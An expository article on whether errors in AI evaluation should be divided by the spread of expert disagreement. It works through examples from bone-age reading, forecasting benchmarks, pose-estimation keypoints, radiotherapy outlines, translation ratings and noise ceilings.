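# Should AI evaluation errors be scaled by how much human experts disagreed?

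## How error and expert disagreement are measured and combined

Researchers usually evaluate an AI system by comparing its answers with reference answers. On many tasks these come from human experts, such as several radiologists reading the same X-ray or several forecasters estimating the probability of the same event. The experts seldom agree completely, so evaluators must decide whether that disagreement should affect how much a model's mistakes count. One practice is to report the gap between the model's answer and the reference unadjusted. The other is to normalize the gap, which means measuring it relative to how much the experts differed from one another.

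Suppose five experts estimate a quantity as 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, and a model answers 60. The model is 10 units from the experts' mean, but the experts' answers span 20 units and one expert also answered 60. If all five had answered between 49 and 51, with the same mean, the model would still be 10 units off, but no expert's answer would be close to its own. The raw error is the same in both cases, but dividing it by the experts' spread makes it much larger in the second. Whether the error should be scaled this way depends on what the experts' disagreement means and what the score is for.

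### Error, consensus and spread

The raw error is the unadjusted distance between the model's answer and the reference. It is 10 in both versions of the example. When the reference comes from several experts, it is a single consensus value, usually the mean, median or majority vote of their answers.

Methods for setting the reference value vary widely, even within one task. Doctors estimate a child's bone age, the maturity of the skeleton, by comparing a hand X-ray with an atlas of typical images. In *Effect of AI-assisted software on inter- and intra-observer variability*, three pediatric radiologists rated each image independently. The reference was their average unless they differed by more than two years, in which case they discussed the image until they agreed. *Atlas-Assisted Bone Age Estimation from Hand–Wrist Radiographs Using Multimodal Large Language Models* relied on one senior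 radiologist for the whole set, after two radiologists had agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 30 images. Using a single reader leaves no record of which images other experts would have disputed. Discussion can also hide disagreement if only the agreed value is kept, because the images on which the experts differed most then appear undisputed.

The expert spread is how much the experts' answers to one item differ. Evaluators usually measure it with the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of an expert's answer from the mean. For the answers 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, it is 7.9. The scaled error is the raw error divided by the spread on the same item, so a model that answers 60 has a raw error of 10 and a scaled error of 10/7.9, or about 1.3. (If the evaluator keeps the sign to distinguish overestimates from underestimates, the result is a z-score.) The range is a poor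 substitute for the standard deviation because it depends only on the two most extreme experts. If seven of nine experts answer 50, one answers 40 and one answers 60, the range is still 20, but the standard deviation is 5 and the same model's scaled error is 2.

Labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" have no units, so their spread has to be measured another way. For yes-or-no labels, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses the variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater says yes. The variance is 0.25 when raters split evenly, 0.09 when nine in ten agree and 0 when all agree. For images with many possible labels, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) divides the entropy of the votes by its largest possible value, which gives a scale from 0 (everyone chose the same label) to 1 (the votes are spread evenly across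 all labels).

Inter-annotator agreement describes a whole set of items and corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard coefficient for two raters, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items. If two raters agree on 90 percent of items, but each calls 90 percent of items safe, they would agree on 82 percent by chance, and kappa is only 0.44. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for panels when everyone rates every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when raters see only some of the items.

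A single coefficient for a whole set does not show how much raters disagreed on each item. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined three software benchmarks for LLM judges, which are language models that rate outputs in place of a human. For code summaries, alpha ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 depending on the criterion, and low-consensus items made up 3 to 12 percent of the set. For commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to their changes, raters disagreed substantially on nearly half. For code readability, nine raters reached an alpha of 0.23. Among the low-consensus code summaries, alpha fell to about zero or below, but this was nearly inevitable because the study had grouped items by agreement. The share of items in each group is more informative, and a single coefficient does not show it.

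### Opinion and outcome as references

Even a very good consensus is an opinion, but some tasks have a reference answer that doesn't depend on opinion, such as whether an event happened, whether a biopsy found a tumor, or whether a proof is correct.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of reference on the same question. The benchmark asks models for probabilities of future events and scores them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. Until a question from a prediction market resolves, the benchmark uses the squared difference from the previous day's crowd forecast instead. Suppose a model forecasts 70 percent when the crowd forecast is 50 percent. While the question is open, the model scores 0.04, entirely because it differs from the crowd. If the event then happens, the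 model scores 0.09 and the crowd 0.25, so the model's forecast was better. If the event does not happen, the model scores 0.49 and the crowd still scores 0.25. Karger and colleagues justify the interim rule by noting that crowd forecasts tend toward the truth as the resolution date approaches, but this supports the rule less well for questions that are years from resolving.

No later event can confirm whether a bone age rating was correct. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* (Martin, Calder and colleagues, 2022) defines the true bone age of an image as the average rating of very many experts. This definition is workable because evaluators can get as close to the true value as they want by asking more experts. However, any bias that all experts share becomes part of the true value.

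Whether a consensus can serve as truth depends on the task. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks in which all raters approximate one shared truth, such as recognizing digits, from tasks in which each rater may hold a different, defensible truth, such as judging whether a remark is offensive. A rater who disagrees with the consensus about a digit has probably made a mistake, but a rater or model that disagrees about whether a remark is offensive may not be wrong.

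High agreement among experts does not mean they are right. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who classified television programs by violence and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. An error that all the experts share does not show up in the spread of their answers, so finding it requires an outcome or an independently checked answer.

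A wide spread among experts therefore suggests an imprecise target when the model is scored against their consensus, but not when it is scored against an outcome, which is the same however much they disagreed. Dividing the error by the spread in that second case makes the scoring more lenient on questions where experts differed.

### Two models, two items

Dividing errors by the experts' spread can change which model scores better. Suppose the spread is 1 on one item and 10 on another, and two models make the following errors.

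| | Item with spread 1 | Item with spread 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, raw error | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Model B, raw error | 1 | 14 | 7.5 |
| Model A, scaled error | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Model B, scaled error | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Model A has the lower mean raw error, but model B has the lower mean scaled error, because dividing by the spread weights each item by one over its spread. A unit of error on the item where experts agreed therefore counts ten times as much as a unit on the item where they disagreed. Model A's error is 2 units higher than model B's on the agreed item, which is 2 scaled units, and 4 units lower on the disputed item, which is only 0.4 scaled units.

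With these errors, the order flips once the larger spread is more than twice the smaller, which is not an extreme difference. It cannot flip if every item has the same spread, or if one model has the smaller error on every item. Normalization can change a ranking when one model does better where experts agree and the other does better where they disagree.

Subtraction, by contrast, doesn't change the gaps between models' mean errors or the models' order. The number subtracted can differ from item to item, but as long as it is the same for every model, all the means fall by the same amount. In the example, subtracting the spreads, 1 and 10, lowers both means by 5.5, to 1.0 for model A and 2.0 for model B, so A still leads by one unit.

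Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) shows that scoring forecasting models relative to the market price does not change their ranking when they all answer the same questions. An evaluator might score a model by its "edge", the market price's Brier score minus the model's own. The price's score on a given question is the same for every model, so it cancels when models are compared. In 25 rounds of ForecastBench, with all models answering the same questions within each round, the rankings by edge and by plain Brier score were identical. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, relies on the same cancellation when comparing runs of the same models with and without the market price in the prompt.

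This holds only if the models answered the same items. ForecastBench at first ranked forecasters by raw Brier scores. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that this worked while every forecaster answered the same questions. Once the question sets diverged, ForecastBench added a difficulty adjustment, which corrects for how badly others did on a question. In the notation of *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the adjustment subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty from the score and adds back an average.

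The correction must also be the same for everyone on a given item. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the Brier score of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts, so two people who answer the same question a month apart can receive different corrections, which can change how they rank against each other.

Some scores use both subtraction and division. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the question's mean Brier score from each forecaster's score, then divides by the standard deviation across forecasters. When everyone answers the same questions, only the division can change their ranking. Because the divisor is the standard deviation of the scores rather than the forecasts, it reflects how much people's performance varied, which is not quite the same as how much they disagreed.

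### The spread of the experts and the precision of their mean

An evaluator can divide a model's error by either the standard deviation of the experts' ratings or the standard error of their mean, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose nine experts rate an item with a standard deviation of 3, and the model's rating differs from their mean by 3. The model's error is one standard deviation, so its rating is about as far from the mean as a typical expert's. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of experts, here 3/√9 = 1, so the same error is three standard errors.

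*On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) describes the standard deviation as the dispersion of the data and the standard error as the precision of the mean. An evaluator needs the standard deviation to judge whether the model would look out of place among the experts, and the standard error to judge whether the panel's mean is precise enough to show that the model departs from it. Only the standard error shrinks systematically as the panel grows. With 36 experts and the same spread, it would be 0.5, and a miss of 3 would be six standard errors, although neither the item nor the model had changed. The formula also assumes that the experts err independently, so adding experts does not reduce an error they share.

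Martin and colleagues tested BoneXpert, a program that reads bone age from X-rays, on 200 images with six expert ratings each. The program's maker employs one of the researchers. The experts' standard deviation was 0.68 years. The program's typical error (root mean square) against their average was 0.45 years, which is about two-thirds of that standard deviation, or 1.6 times the standard error of the average (0.68/√6, or 0.28 years). Part of the 0.45 comes from error in the experts' average, and that part shrinks as more experts contribute ratings. If the two sources of error are independent, their squares add, so the program's own error is √(0.45² − 0.28²), or about 0.35 years. The paper gives 0.33 because it reports the standard error as 0.31.

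Laboratory science has separate scores for these purposes. In proficiency testing, an organizer sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares each result with an assigned value. Eurachem, a European network of analytical chemistry organizations, describes two such scores in its leaflet *Understanding PT performance assessment*. The z score divides the difference between the result and the assigned value by a standard deviation chosen for the assessment. The zeta score divides it by the combined uncertainty of the assigned value and the laboratory's own result. By convention, a score of up to 2 is acceptable and a score of 3 or more is not. The model that misses nine experts by 3 would pass on the z score if the divisor is the experts' spread. It would fail on the zeta score if it reports no uncertainty of its own.

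Eurachem advises using a modified z score, which adds the uncertainty of the assigned value to the divisor, whenever that uncertainty exceeds 0.3 of the standard deviation. If the assigned value is the mean of n experts and the standard deviation is that of their ratings, the ratio of uncertainty to standard deviation is 1/√n, so the advice covers every panel of 11 or fewer. That includes the bone-age and software panels above, which had three to nine raters.

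In *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison* (2022), the International Organization for Standardization allows the divisor to be a standard deviation computed from the participants' results in the same round or one that the organizer fixes beforehand. The organization sees a general advantage in using a criterion independent of those results, especially a consistent one that reflects what the measurements are for.

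### Five positions

Evaluators of AI systems have taken five main positions on what to do with expert disagreement.

- Divide each error by the experts' spread on that item, so that a miss counts for less where the experts differed more.
- Compare the model with a human rater, by grading one rater against the rest in the same way as the model (a held-out human baseline).
- Give up the single reference and score the model against the whole distribution of human answers, with the share of raters who chose each answer (soft labels) as the target.
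- Adjust for how badly other forecasters or models did on the item, and leave the experts' disagreement out of it.
- Keep the raw error, and let the intended use decide how large an error is tolerable.

Whether an AI judge passes can depend on whether it is compared with a human rater or held to an absolute standard. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an expert and a non-expert labeled 90 items and agreed little better than chance, with a kappa of 0.17. Every LLM judge agreed with the expert slightly better than the non-expert did. The judges therefore pass when compared with a human rater, even though they and the humans all fail by an absolute standard of reliability. The comparison is also easier to pass because that human rater was not an expert.

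Much of the dispute is about facts. The spread of experts' answers helps show how reliable the reference answer is if they disagree most on the items they most often get wrong, but much less so if they often make the same mistakes. It also matters whether the disagreement comes from ambiguous items, careless raters or real differences in values, and whether a panel of three or five can measure it on a single item. The remaining question, which is about purpose, is whether a large error does any less harm because the experts would have disagreed about the answer.

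## Dividing error by the experts' spread

In the bone-age study of BoneXpert, the experts' ratings of an image had a standard deviation of 0.68 years. If the program's rating falls 0.4 years from the experts' mean, about half of the experts' own ratings are at least that far away, so a doctor who saw all the ratings without names could not pick out the program's by its distance. An evaluator who called the program's rating a mistake would have to say the same of those experts' ratings. The best argument for dividing by the spread is that an answer whose error is smaller than the differences among competent people looks like an ordinary expert's answer.

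Dividing also puts errors in different units on one scale, which is necessary for a meaningful average. For example, an AI might be off by 0.4 years on a bone age and by 3 millimeters on the width of a tumor. If the experts' spreads are 0.68 years and 2 millimeters, the scaled errors are 0.6 and 1.5.

The first argument works for one item at a time. Suppose a model overestimates every item by half a standard deviation. No single answer looks odd, but over 100 items the model's mean z-score is 0.5, while an unbiased expert's mean would usually fall within 0.2 of zero. An evaluator who drops the signs of the errors, or who counts every answer inside the spread as correct, will miss this bias.

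### The argument from maximum likelihood

There is also a statistical argument for dividing. Let yᵢ be an expert's rating of item i, and assume that such ratings follow a normal distribution around the item's true value with standard deviation σᵢ. A model gives the answer mᵢ. If that answer is the true value, the probability density of the expert's rating is

1/(σᵢ√(2π)) × exp(−(yᵢ − mᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²)

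With independent items, the densities multiply. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives

Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ)² / 2σᵢ² + Σ ln σᵢ + a constant

Only the first sum depends on the model, so the model that makes the experts' ratings most probable has the smallest sum of squared scaled errors. This sum weights each squared raw error by 1/σᵢ². If the reference is the mean of nᵢ ratings, its variance is σᵢ²/nᵢ and the weight becomes nᵢ/σᵢ². The ranking of models stays the same if every item has the same number of raters.

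In the earlier example with two models and two items, model A had scaled errors of 3.0 and 1.0, and model B had 1.0 and 1.4. The squares add up to 10 for A and 2.96 for B. Half the difference is 3.52, so the reference ratings are about 34 times (e^3.52) as probable if B's answers are the true values as they are if A's are. Model B scores better because it is closer on the item where the reference is precise. The reference for the other item could easily be 10 units off, so that rating is weak evidence about which model is closer to the truth.

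The derivation assumes that the experts' ratings center on the true value, which fails when the experts share an error. It also assumes that only the experts' ratings are noisy. If the model's answers have error variance τ², the gap between the model's answer and the rating has variance τ² + σᵢ², and the weight should be 1/(τ² + σᵢ²). If τ is 5 and two items have spreads of 1 and 10, the item with the smaller spread should get about 5 times the weight of the other, rather than 100 times. Weights of 1/σᵢ² are right only when the experts are much noisier than the model.

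### Keypoints in photographs

COCO, a large collection of labeled photographs, has a benchmark for pose estimation, in which a model locates points on the body such as eyes, wrists and hips. Its score, Object Keypoint Similarity, has human disagreement built in. For each keypoint, the similarity is

ks = exp(−d² / 2s²k²)

where d is the distance in pixels between the model's point and the annotated one, s is the size of the person in the image, and k is a constant for that type of keypoint. *SDPose* (2025) defines s as the square root of the area that the person covers. A person's overall score is the mean of the similarities over the labeled keypoints.

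The constants come from 5,000 images that people annotated redundantly, according to *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation* (Ronchi and Perona, 2017). For each type of keypoint, σ is the standard deviation of the positions annotators marked, relative to the size of the person, and k is twice σ (*Hard hat wearing detection based on head keypoint localization*, 2021). In a public implementation, *Calculate OKS(Object Keypoints Similarity) from two sets of keypoints*, σ ranges from 0.025 for the eyes, which people locate consistently, to 0.107 for the hips, where they have to guess at a joint under clothing.

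Suppose a person covers 40,000 pixels, so that s is 200, and a model misses one eye and one hip by 10 pixels each.

| | Eye | Hip |
|---|---|---|
| σ, relative to the person's size | 0.025 | 0.107 |
| Annotators' standard deviation in pixels | 5 | 21.4 |
| Model's error in those standard deviations | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| Keypoint similarity | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The model would have to miss the hip by about 43 pixels before its similarity fell to 0.61.

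Because k is 2σ, the similarity equals exp(−z²/8), where z is the scaled error. The exponent is the same squared scaled error as in the likelihood, apart from a constant factor. But the benchmark averages the similarities instead of adding up the exponents, so one very bad keypoint cannot outweigh the rest. Misses of 10 and 50 standard deviations both score almost zero.

COCO then counts a detected person as correct if the overall score reaches a threshold, and it averages the results over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. *FISICA* (2026), which describes a posture assessment service, still reports this metric with the official constants. If every keypoint misses by exactly one human standard deviation, the person scores 0.88 and passes eight of the ten thresholds. To pass the last two, a model's keypoints have to be closer to the annotation than annotators' keypoints typically are to each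 other. COCO therefore distinguishes between errors within the human spread, although the argument from indistinguishability suggests treating them as equal.

Ronchi and Perona draw such a line by counting a keypoint as good if its similarity exceeds 0.85, which they take to be the margin of human error. They call it "jitter" if the similarity is between 0.5 and 0.85. About 75 percent of the keypoints from the two best systems in COCO's 2016 competition were good. Jitter was most common on the hips, even though they have the widest tolerance, so in this case a large divisor did not hide the models' difficulty in placing them.

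Each type of keypoint has one constant for all images, so a hip under a winter coat gets the same σ as a hip in a swimsuit. This is coarser than using each item's own spread. It also makes it tempting to reuse constants on new material. *Automatic infant 2D pose estimation from videos* (2024) applied COCO's constants to babies. The hard-hat study took its constant for the head, 0.026, from another dataset because it had too few repeated annotations of its own. *Deep Learning-Based Automatic Diagnosis System for Developmental Dysplasia of the Hip* (2022) measured new constants for landmarks on hip X-rays, which is sounder if the divisor is supposed to represent human consistency on the task at hand. *CoMotion* (2025), which used the score to match poses to one another, replaced all the constants with a single one and so lost the link to human disagreement.

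### Outlines on medical scans

Before radiotherapy for head and neck cancer, clinicians outline the healthy organs that the radiation should spare. Agreement between two outlines is usually measured by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume they share divided by the sum of their volumes. Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues (2018) objected in *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy* that the shared volume is a poor measure of how much of the border a clinician has to redraw when correcting a model's outline. An outline of a large organ can have a high Dice coefficient even if much of its border is slightly wrong.

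Their alternative, surface Dice, compares the borders. An evaluator chooses a tolerance τ in millimeters and calculates the fraction of the combined area of the model's surface and the reference surface that lies within τ of the other surface. A score of 0.95 means roughly 5 percent of the border needs correcting.

To set the tolerance for each organ, Nikolov and colleagues had expert clinicians independently outline the same organs on seven scans, measured the distances between their surfaces, and took the 95th percentile. They rounded each tolerance to a distance that the scan's grid of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) could represent. Checking an error against this tolerance is equivalent to dividing it by a human spread and checking whether the result is at most 1. This is cruder than COCO's smooth curve. With a tolerance of 2 millimeters, a point 1.9 millimeters off counts as correct,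 and a point 2.1 millimeters off counts as wrong, the same as one 20 millimeters off.

On 24 test scans, the model scored within 5 percentage points of the radiographers (the staff who usually draw the outlines) on 19 of 21 organs. The exceptions were the brainstem, where it scored 83.0 percent to their 96.7, and the right lens, where it scored 84.7 to their 96.2. Surface Dice also changed which organs looked difficult. By ordinary Dice, the model did far better on the brain (99.0) than on the left cochlea (81.8), an inner-ear structure of about 66 cubic millimeters. By surface Dice, it scored 95.1 on the brain and 98.6 on the cochlea. The tolerance alone does not explain this reversal, because part of it comes from measuring surfaces instead of volumes.

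*Clinically Applicable Segmentation of Head and Neck Anatomy for Radiotherapy* (Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues, 2021) cites later studies in which surface Dice tracked the time clinicians needed for corrections better than ordinary Dice did. This is good evidence for measuring borders, but weaker evidence for basing the tolerance on expert disagreement, because a fixed tolerance might track correction time just as well.

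Both versions of the paper acknowledge that disagreement among the experts may have widened the tolerances in the model's favor. Their example is the spinal cord, where it is unclear whether the outline should include the nerve roots. Because the whole organ has one tolerance, a dispute about one part can loosen the standard everywhere. If the disputed part accounts for less than 5 percent of the measured distances, it has little effect on the 95th percentile. If it accounts for 10 percent, the dispute determines the tolerance, even where the experts agreed on the border to within a millimeter.

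Other researchers set the tolerance differently, and not always from expert data. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) suggests agreement between raters as one basis. *Non-inferiority of Deep Learning Acute Ischemic Stroke Segmentation on Non-Contrast CT* (2022) uses 5 millimeters, based on the average distance between experts' surfaces, which is normally stricter than using the 95th percentile. *CHAOS Challenge* (2020), a competition in outlining abdominal organs, set its scoring thresholds from the differences between experts and between two attempts by the same expert. *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, a study of prostate radiotherapy, fixes the tolerance at 1 millimeter. Surface Dice scores from papers with different tolerances are therefore not comparable, even for the same organ.

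### Earnings surprises

Finance has an older version of the same calculation. Before a company reports quarterly earnings, analysts forecast its earnings per share. The standardized earnings surprise is the reported figure minus the analysts' mean forecast, divided by the standard deviation of their forecasts. If the mean forecast is $1.00 and the company reports $1.10, the surprise is 5 when the standard deviation is 2 cents and 0.5 when it is 20 cents. In the first case the result is far outside what the analysts expected, while in the second some of them probably forecast more than $1.10. Researchers also use other divisors, such as the share price or the standard deviation of the company's past surprises.

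Here the experts' consensus is the forecast being tested and the reported figure is the reference, the reverse of the bone-age example. An evaluator could grade an AI forecaster the same way, by dividing its distance from the reported figure by the analysts' spread. A forecast of $1.04 would be off by 6 cents, for a scaled error of 3 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

The likelihood argument does not automatically apply here, because the error is measured against the actual earnings rather than the experts' consensus. The experts' spread can serve only as a proxy for how unpredictable the earnings were, and whether it does is an empirical question.

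### Standardizing raters instead of items

Machine translation researchers have long used z-scores too, but for a different purpose. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition between translation systems. In its direct assessments, people rated translations from 0 to 100. The organizers standardized each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. They then averaged the results for each segment and system, as *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) describes for the competitions of 2016 to 2018. These z-scores were the official ranking criterion when *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) appeared.

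Standardizing in this way corrects for a rater's leniency but not for an item's ambiguity. Suppose one rater gives three translations 60, 70 and 80 and another gives the same three 80, 90 and 100. Both sets become −1, 0 and 1, which correctly removes the apparent disagreement, since the raters differ only in how they use the scale. If the second rater had instead given 100, 90 and 80, the z-scores for the first translation would be −1 and 1, so the disagreement would remain. The calculation does not reduce the weight of an error on that translation. *ELQA* (2022), which used per-rater z-scores for answers to questions about English, similarly notes that the calculation ignores which answers belong to the same question.

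Per-rater z-scores can change how systems rank. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), rankings by raw scores and by z-scores differed, and they differed more when raters heard audio in addition to reading text. The study collected fewer judgments per system than WMT did, so some of the differences may be noise, and the z-score rankings are not necessarily better.

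Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested whether z-scores make rankings more repeatable. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked the errors in each translation, and simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings. They measured the probability that all the significant differences between systems in one study would point the same way in a second. Z-scores raised that probability, but often only modestly when the study was well designed. The gains were larger when a few raters scored most of the translations, or when different raters scored different systems' versions of the same document.

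When one rater scores every system's version of a document, that rater's leniency shifts all the systems by the same amount and cancels out of the comparison, just as subtracting a constant from every model's error does. When raters see different systems, a system can gain by drawing lenient raters. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only "weakly" and warn that a more stable ranking may still be biased away from the true one. This could happen, for example, if a rater receives mostly poor translations, because standardizing would remove that rater's low mean even though it reflects the quality of the translations.

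In 2024, WMT's main task adopted error span annotation, in which people mark the errors in a translation and then score it from 0 to 100. The organizers reported average scores on that scale instead of z-scores. Neither practice is a precedent for scaling a model's errors by how much experts disagreed on an item.

### When the spread is close to zero

If all the experts give the same answer, the spread is zero and the scaled error is undefined. This is common when answers are round numbers or panels are small, as when two analysts both forecast $1.00. A tiny spread is worse, because the result looks like a valid score. Suppose a model's errors on three items are 1, 2 and 5 and the experts' spreads are 0.1, 2 and 5. The scaled errors are 10, 1 and 1, so the first item makes up five-sixths of the total even though its raw error is the smallest.

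The simplest remedy is to set a floor for the divisor. With a floor of 1, all three scaled errors become 1. The choice of floor can change a ranking, so it should be justified, for example by the resolution of the measurement or the smallest difference that matters in practice. A smoother version, motivated by the likelihood argument, divides by √(τ² + σᵢ²), where τ is the typical size of the model's own error. This divisor never falls below τ, however closely the experts agree.

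Clipping instead caps the scaled error, for example at 5. This stops one item from dominating the average, but a model that misses by 6 standard deviations scores the same as one that misses by 60. COCO's curve and the cutoff in surface Dice both have this effect.

A third remedy is to pool the spread over many items of the same type, as COCO does for each keypoint and Nikolov and colleagues do for each organ. Pooling helps most with small panels, because a standard deviation from three raters is very unstable. However, an unusually ambiguous item then gets no extra allowance. Partial pooling is a compromise that combines the item's own variance with the pooled variance. Suppose three experts agree exactly on an item, and the pooled standard deviation for items of that type is 2. The item's own variance of 0 has two degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of experts). If the evaluator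 gives the pooled variance of 4 the weight of four degrees of freedom, the combined variance is (4 × 4 + 2 × 0)/6, or 2.7, and the divisor is 1.6. With 30 experts in exact agreement, the same formula gives a divisor of 0.7, because the item's own data get more weight.

### When a careless rater widens the spread

A rater who isn't paying attention makes the experts look more divided than they are, which makes the model look better. Suppose four experts answer 49, 50, 50 and 51, a fifth mistakenly enters 80, and the model answers 60. The mean is 56 and the standard deviation is 13.4, so the model's scaled error is 0.3. Without the fifth answer, the mean is 50, the standard deviation is 0.8, and the scaled error is about 12.

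Evaluators can screen the raters before computing any spread. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes how WMT's organizers included control items among the translations and used them to filter out bad annotations before standardizing the rest. Evaluators can also estimate each rater's reliability from the ratings themselves, as *STABLEVAL* (2026) does. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human judgments, raters were unanimous on only 16.6 percent of the answers, but the method classed only 8.2 percent as highly ambiguous. The raters also varied substantially in estimated reliability. If these estimates are right, an evaluator who treated all disagreement as ambiguity would excuse many errors on answers that were fairly clear. But the estimates depend heavily on how often a rater agrees with the others, so a careful expert who is often in the minority can look unreliable.

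A robust measure of spread limits the influence of extreme answers without excluding anyone. One such measure is the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.48 to match the standard deviation for normally distributed answers. For the five answers above, the median is 50 and the median distance from it is 1, so the robust spread is 1.5 and the model's scaled error is 6.7. However, this measure reaches zero more easily than the standard deviation does. It would be zero if the answers were 50, 50, 50, 51 and 80, so it also needs a floor. Robust measures also fail when careless ratings make up too much of the data. If three clinicians outline an organ and an evaluator compares the outlines in pairs, a careless clinician affects two of the three comparisons, and even the median of the distances may mostly reflect that person's outlines.

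Screening can also go too far. *Overview of the Head and Neck Tumor Segmentation* (2024), which describes a 2024 competition in outlining these tumors, measured how much observers varied but left out the patients on whom they had differed so much that only the senior physician's outline remained. Those patients' tumors may well have been the hardest to outline, and a tolerance based on the remaining cases would be too strict for them.

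## Comparing the model with a human rater

Comparing the model with a human rater pools expert disagreement as far as possible, across the whole dataset. The evaluator leaves each error unscaled, computes one score for the dataset, and asks whether another qualified person would have scored as well as the model.

The argument for comparing a model with a human rater is that the model's score against human labels means little on its own. Suppose a model matches the majority of a panel of radiologists on 78 percent of X-rays. The model is poor if a radiologist from outside the panel would match the majority on 95 percent, but it is a plausible substitute if that radiologist would match it on only 79 percent. Using one human baseline for the whole dataset also doesn't change how the models rank.

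### Correction for attenuation

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much random measurement error weakens a correlation. The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variance across items that comes from real differences between the items, with noise making up the rest. If two measurements X and Y have reliabilities ρ(X) and ρ(Y), Spearman's correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(ρ(X) × ρ(Y))

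For an AI system, X is the model's answers and Y is the experts' average rating. A model that always gives the same answer to the same item has a reliability of 1, so even a perfect model would have an expected correlation of only √ρ(Y) with the experts' average. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling.

Researchers usually estimate the reliability by splitting the raters into two random halves, averaging the ratings within each half, and correlating the two sets of averages. Averages from half the raters are noisier than averages from all of them, so researchers correct for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of the mean of K ratings as Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of a single rating.

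*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares a model's estimates of how safe a place looks with people's ratings of the same images. The correlation was 0.262. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.525, so the noise ceiling is √0.525, or 0.72, and the corrected correlation is 0.262/0.72, or 0.36. (The study reports a ceiling of 0.737 and a corrected correlation of 0.355.) Noise in the ratings therefore explains only a small part of the low correlation. It would have mattered more with fewer raters. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, so the ceiling would have been 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.91 with 30.

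On the same figures, the model looks much better when compared with a typical rater. Under Spearman's assumptions, one person's ratings would correlate with the average of the others at about √(0.138 × 0.525), or 0.27. The model, at 0.26, is therefore about as good as one more rater, even though it reaches little more than a third of the ceiling. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes these two standards. The correlation between one left-out rater and the rest shows how well a typical person would do, while the square root of the reliability shows how well an ideal model would do if it knew the average rating of the whole population of raters. "Human-level" usually refers to the typical person, which is an easy standard to meet when individual raters are noisy.

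Ceilings are also easy to misread. *VIPBench* (2026), a benchmark on whether two recordings sound like the same speaker, found a reliability of 0.705 and used it as the highest R² (share of variance explained) that a model can reach. The equivalent ceiling for a correlation is 0.84, so a model with a correlation of 0.70 still has room to improve. A low ceiling can also reflect small differences between items rather than disagreement between people. Pairs of clips cut from one recording had low reliability, although about 37 listeners judged each pair, because nearly all of these pairs received similar judgments. When items differ so little, even a small amount of noise makes up much of the total variation.

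Evaluators also have to decide whether to correct for the model's own inconsistency. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) does so by training ten versions of each model and lowering the ceiling if their predictions differ. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) sets out the full correction but reports the uncorrected correlation beside the human ceiling. Correcting for both human and model noise is reasonable when testing whether a type of model captures human perception. If people will use the model, it is better to leave its inconsistency in the score, since a user gets one version, with any quirks from its training.

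All of these corrections treat human disagreement as random noise around a shared value. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes the two usual ways of estimating a ceiling for brain recordings, both of which also assume that the noise is independent and equally large in every recording. Equal noise is a doubtful assumption for ratings because some items are more ambiguous than others. Cumlin's *Rho-Perfect* (2026) derives a ceiling that allows the noise to differ by item, and validates it by checking that the square of the ceiling predicts the correlation between repeated rounds of rating.

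### When the corrected value exceeds 1

Spearman's formula can give a correlation above 1, which is impossible. For example, if the observed correlation is 0.6 and the estimated reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.6/√0.30, or about 1.10. When this happens, either an estimated reliability is too low by chance, or the errors in the two measurements are related and have inflated the observed correlation.

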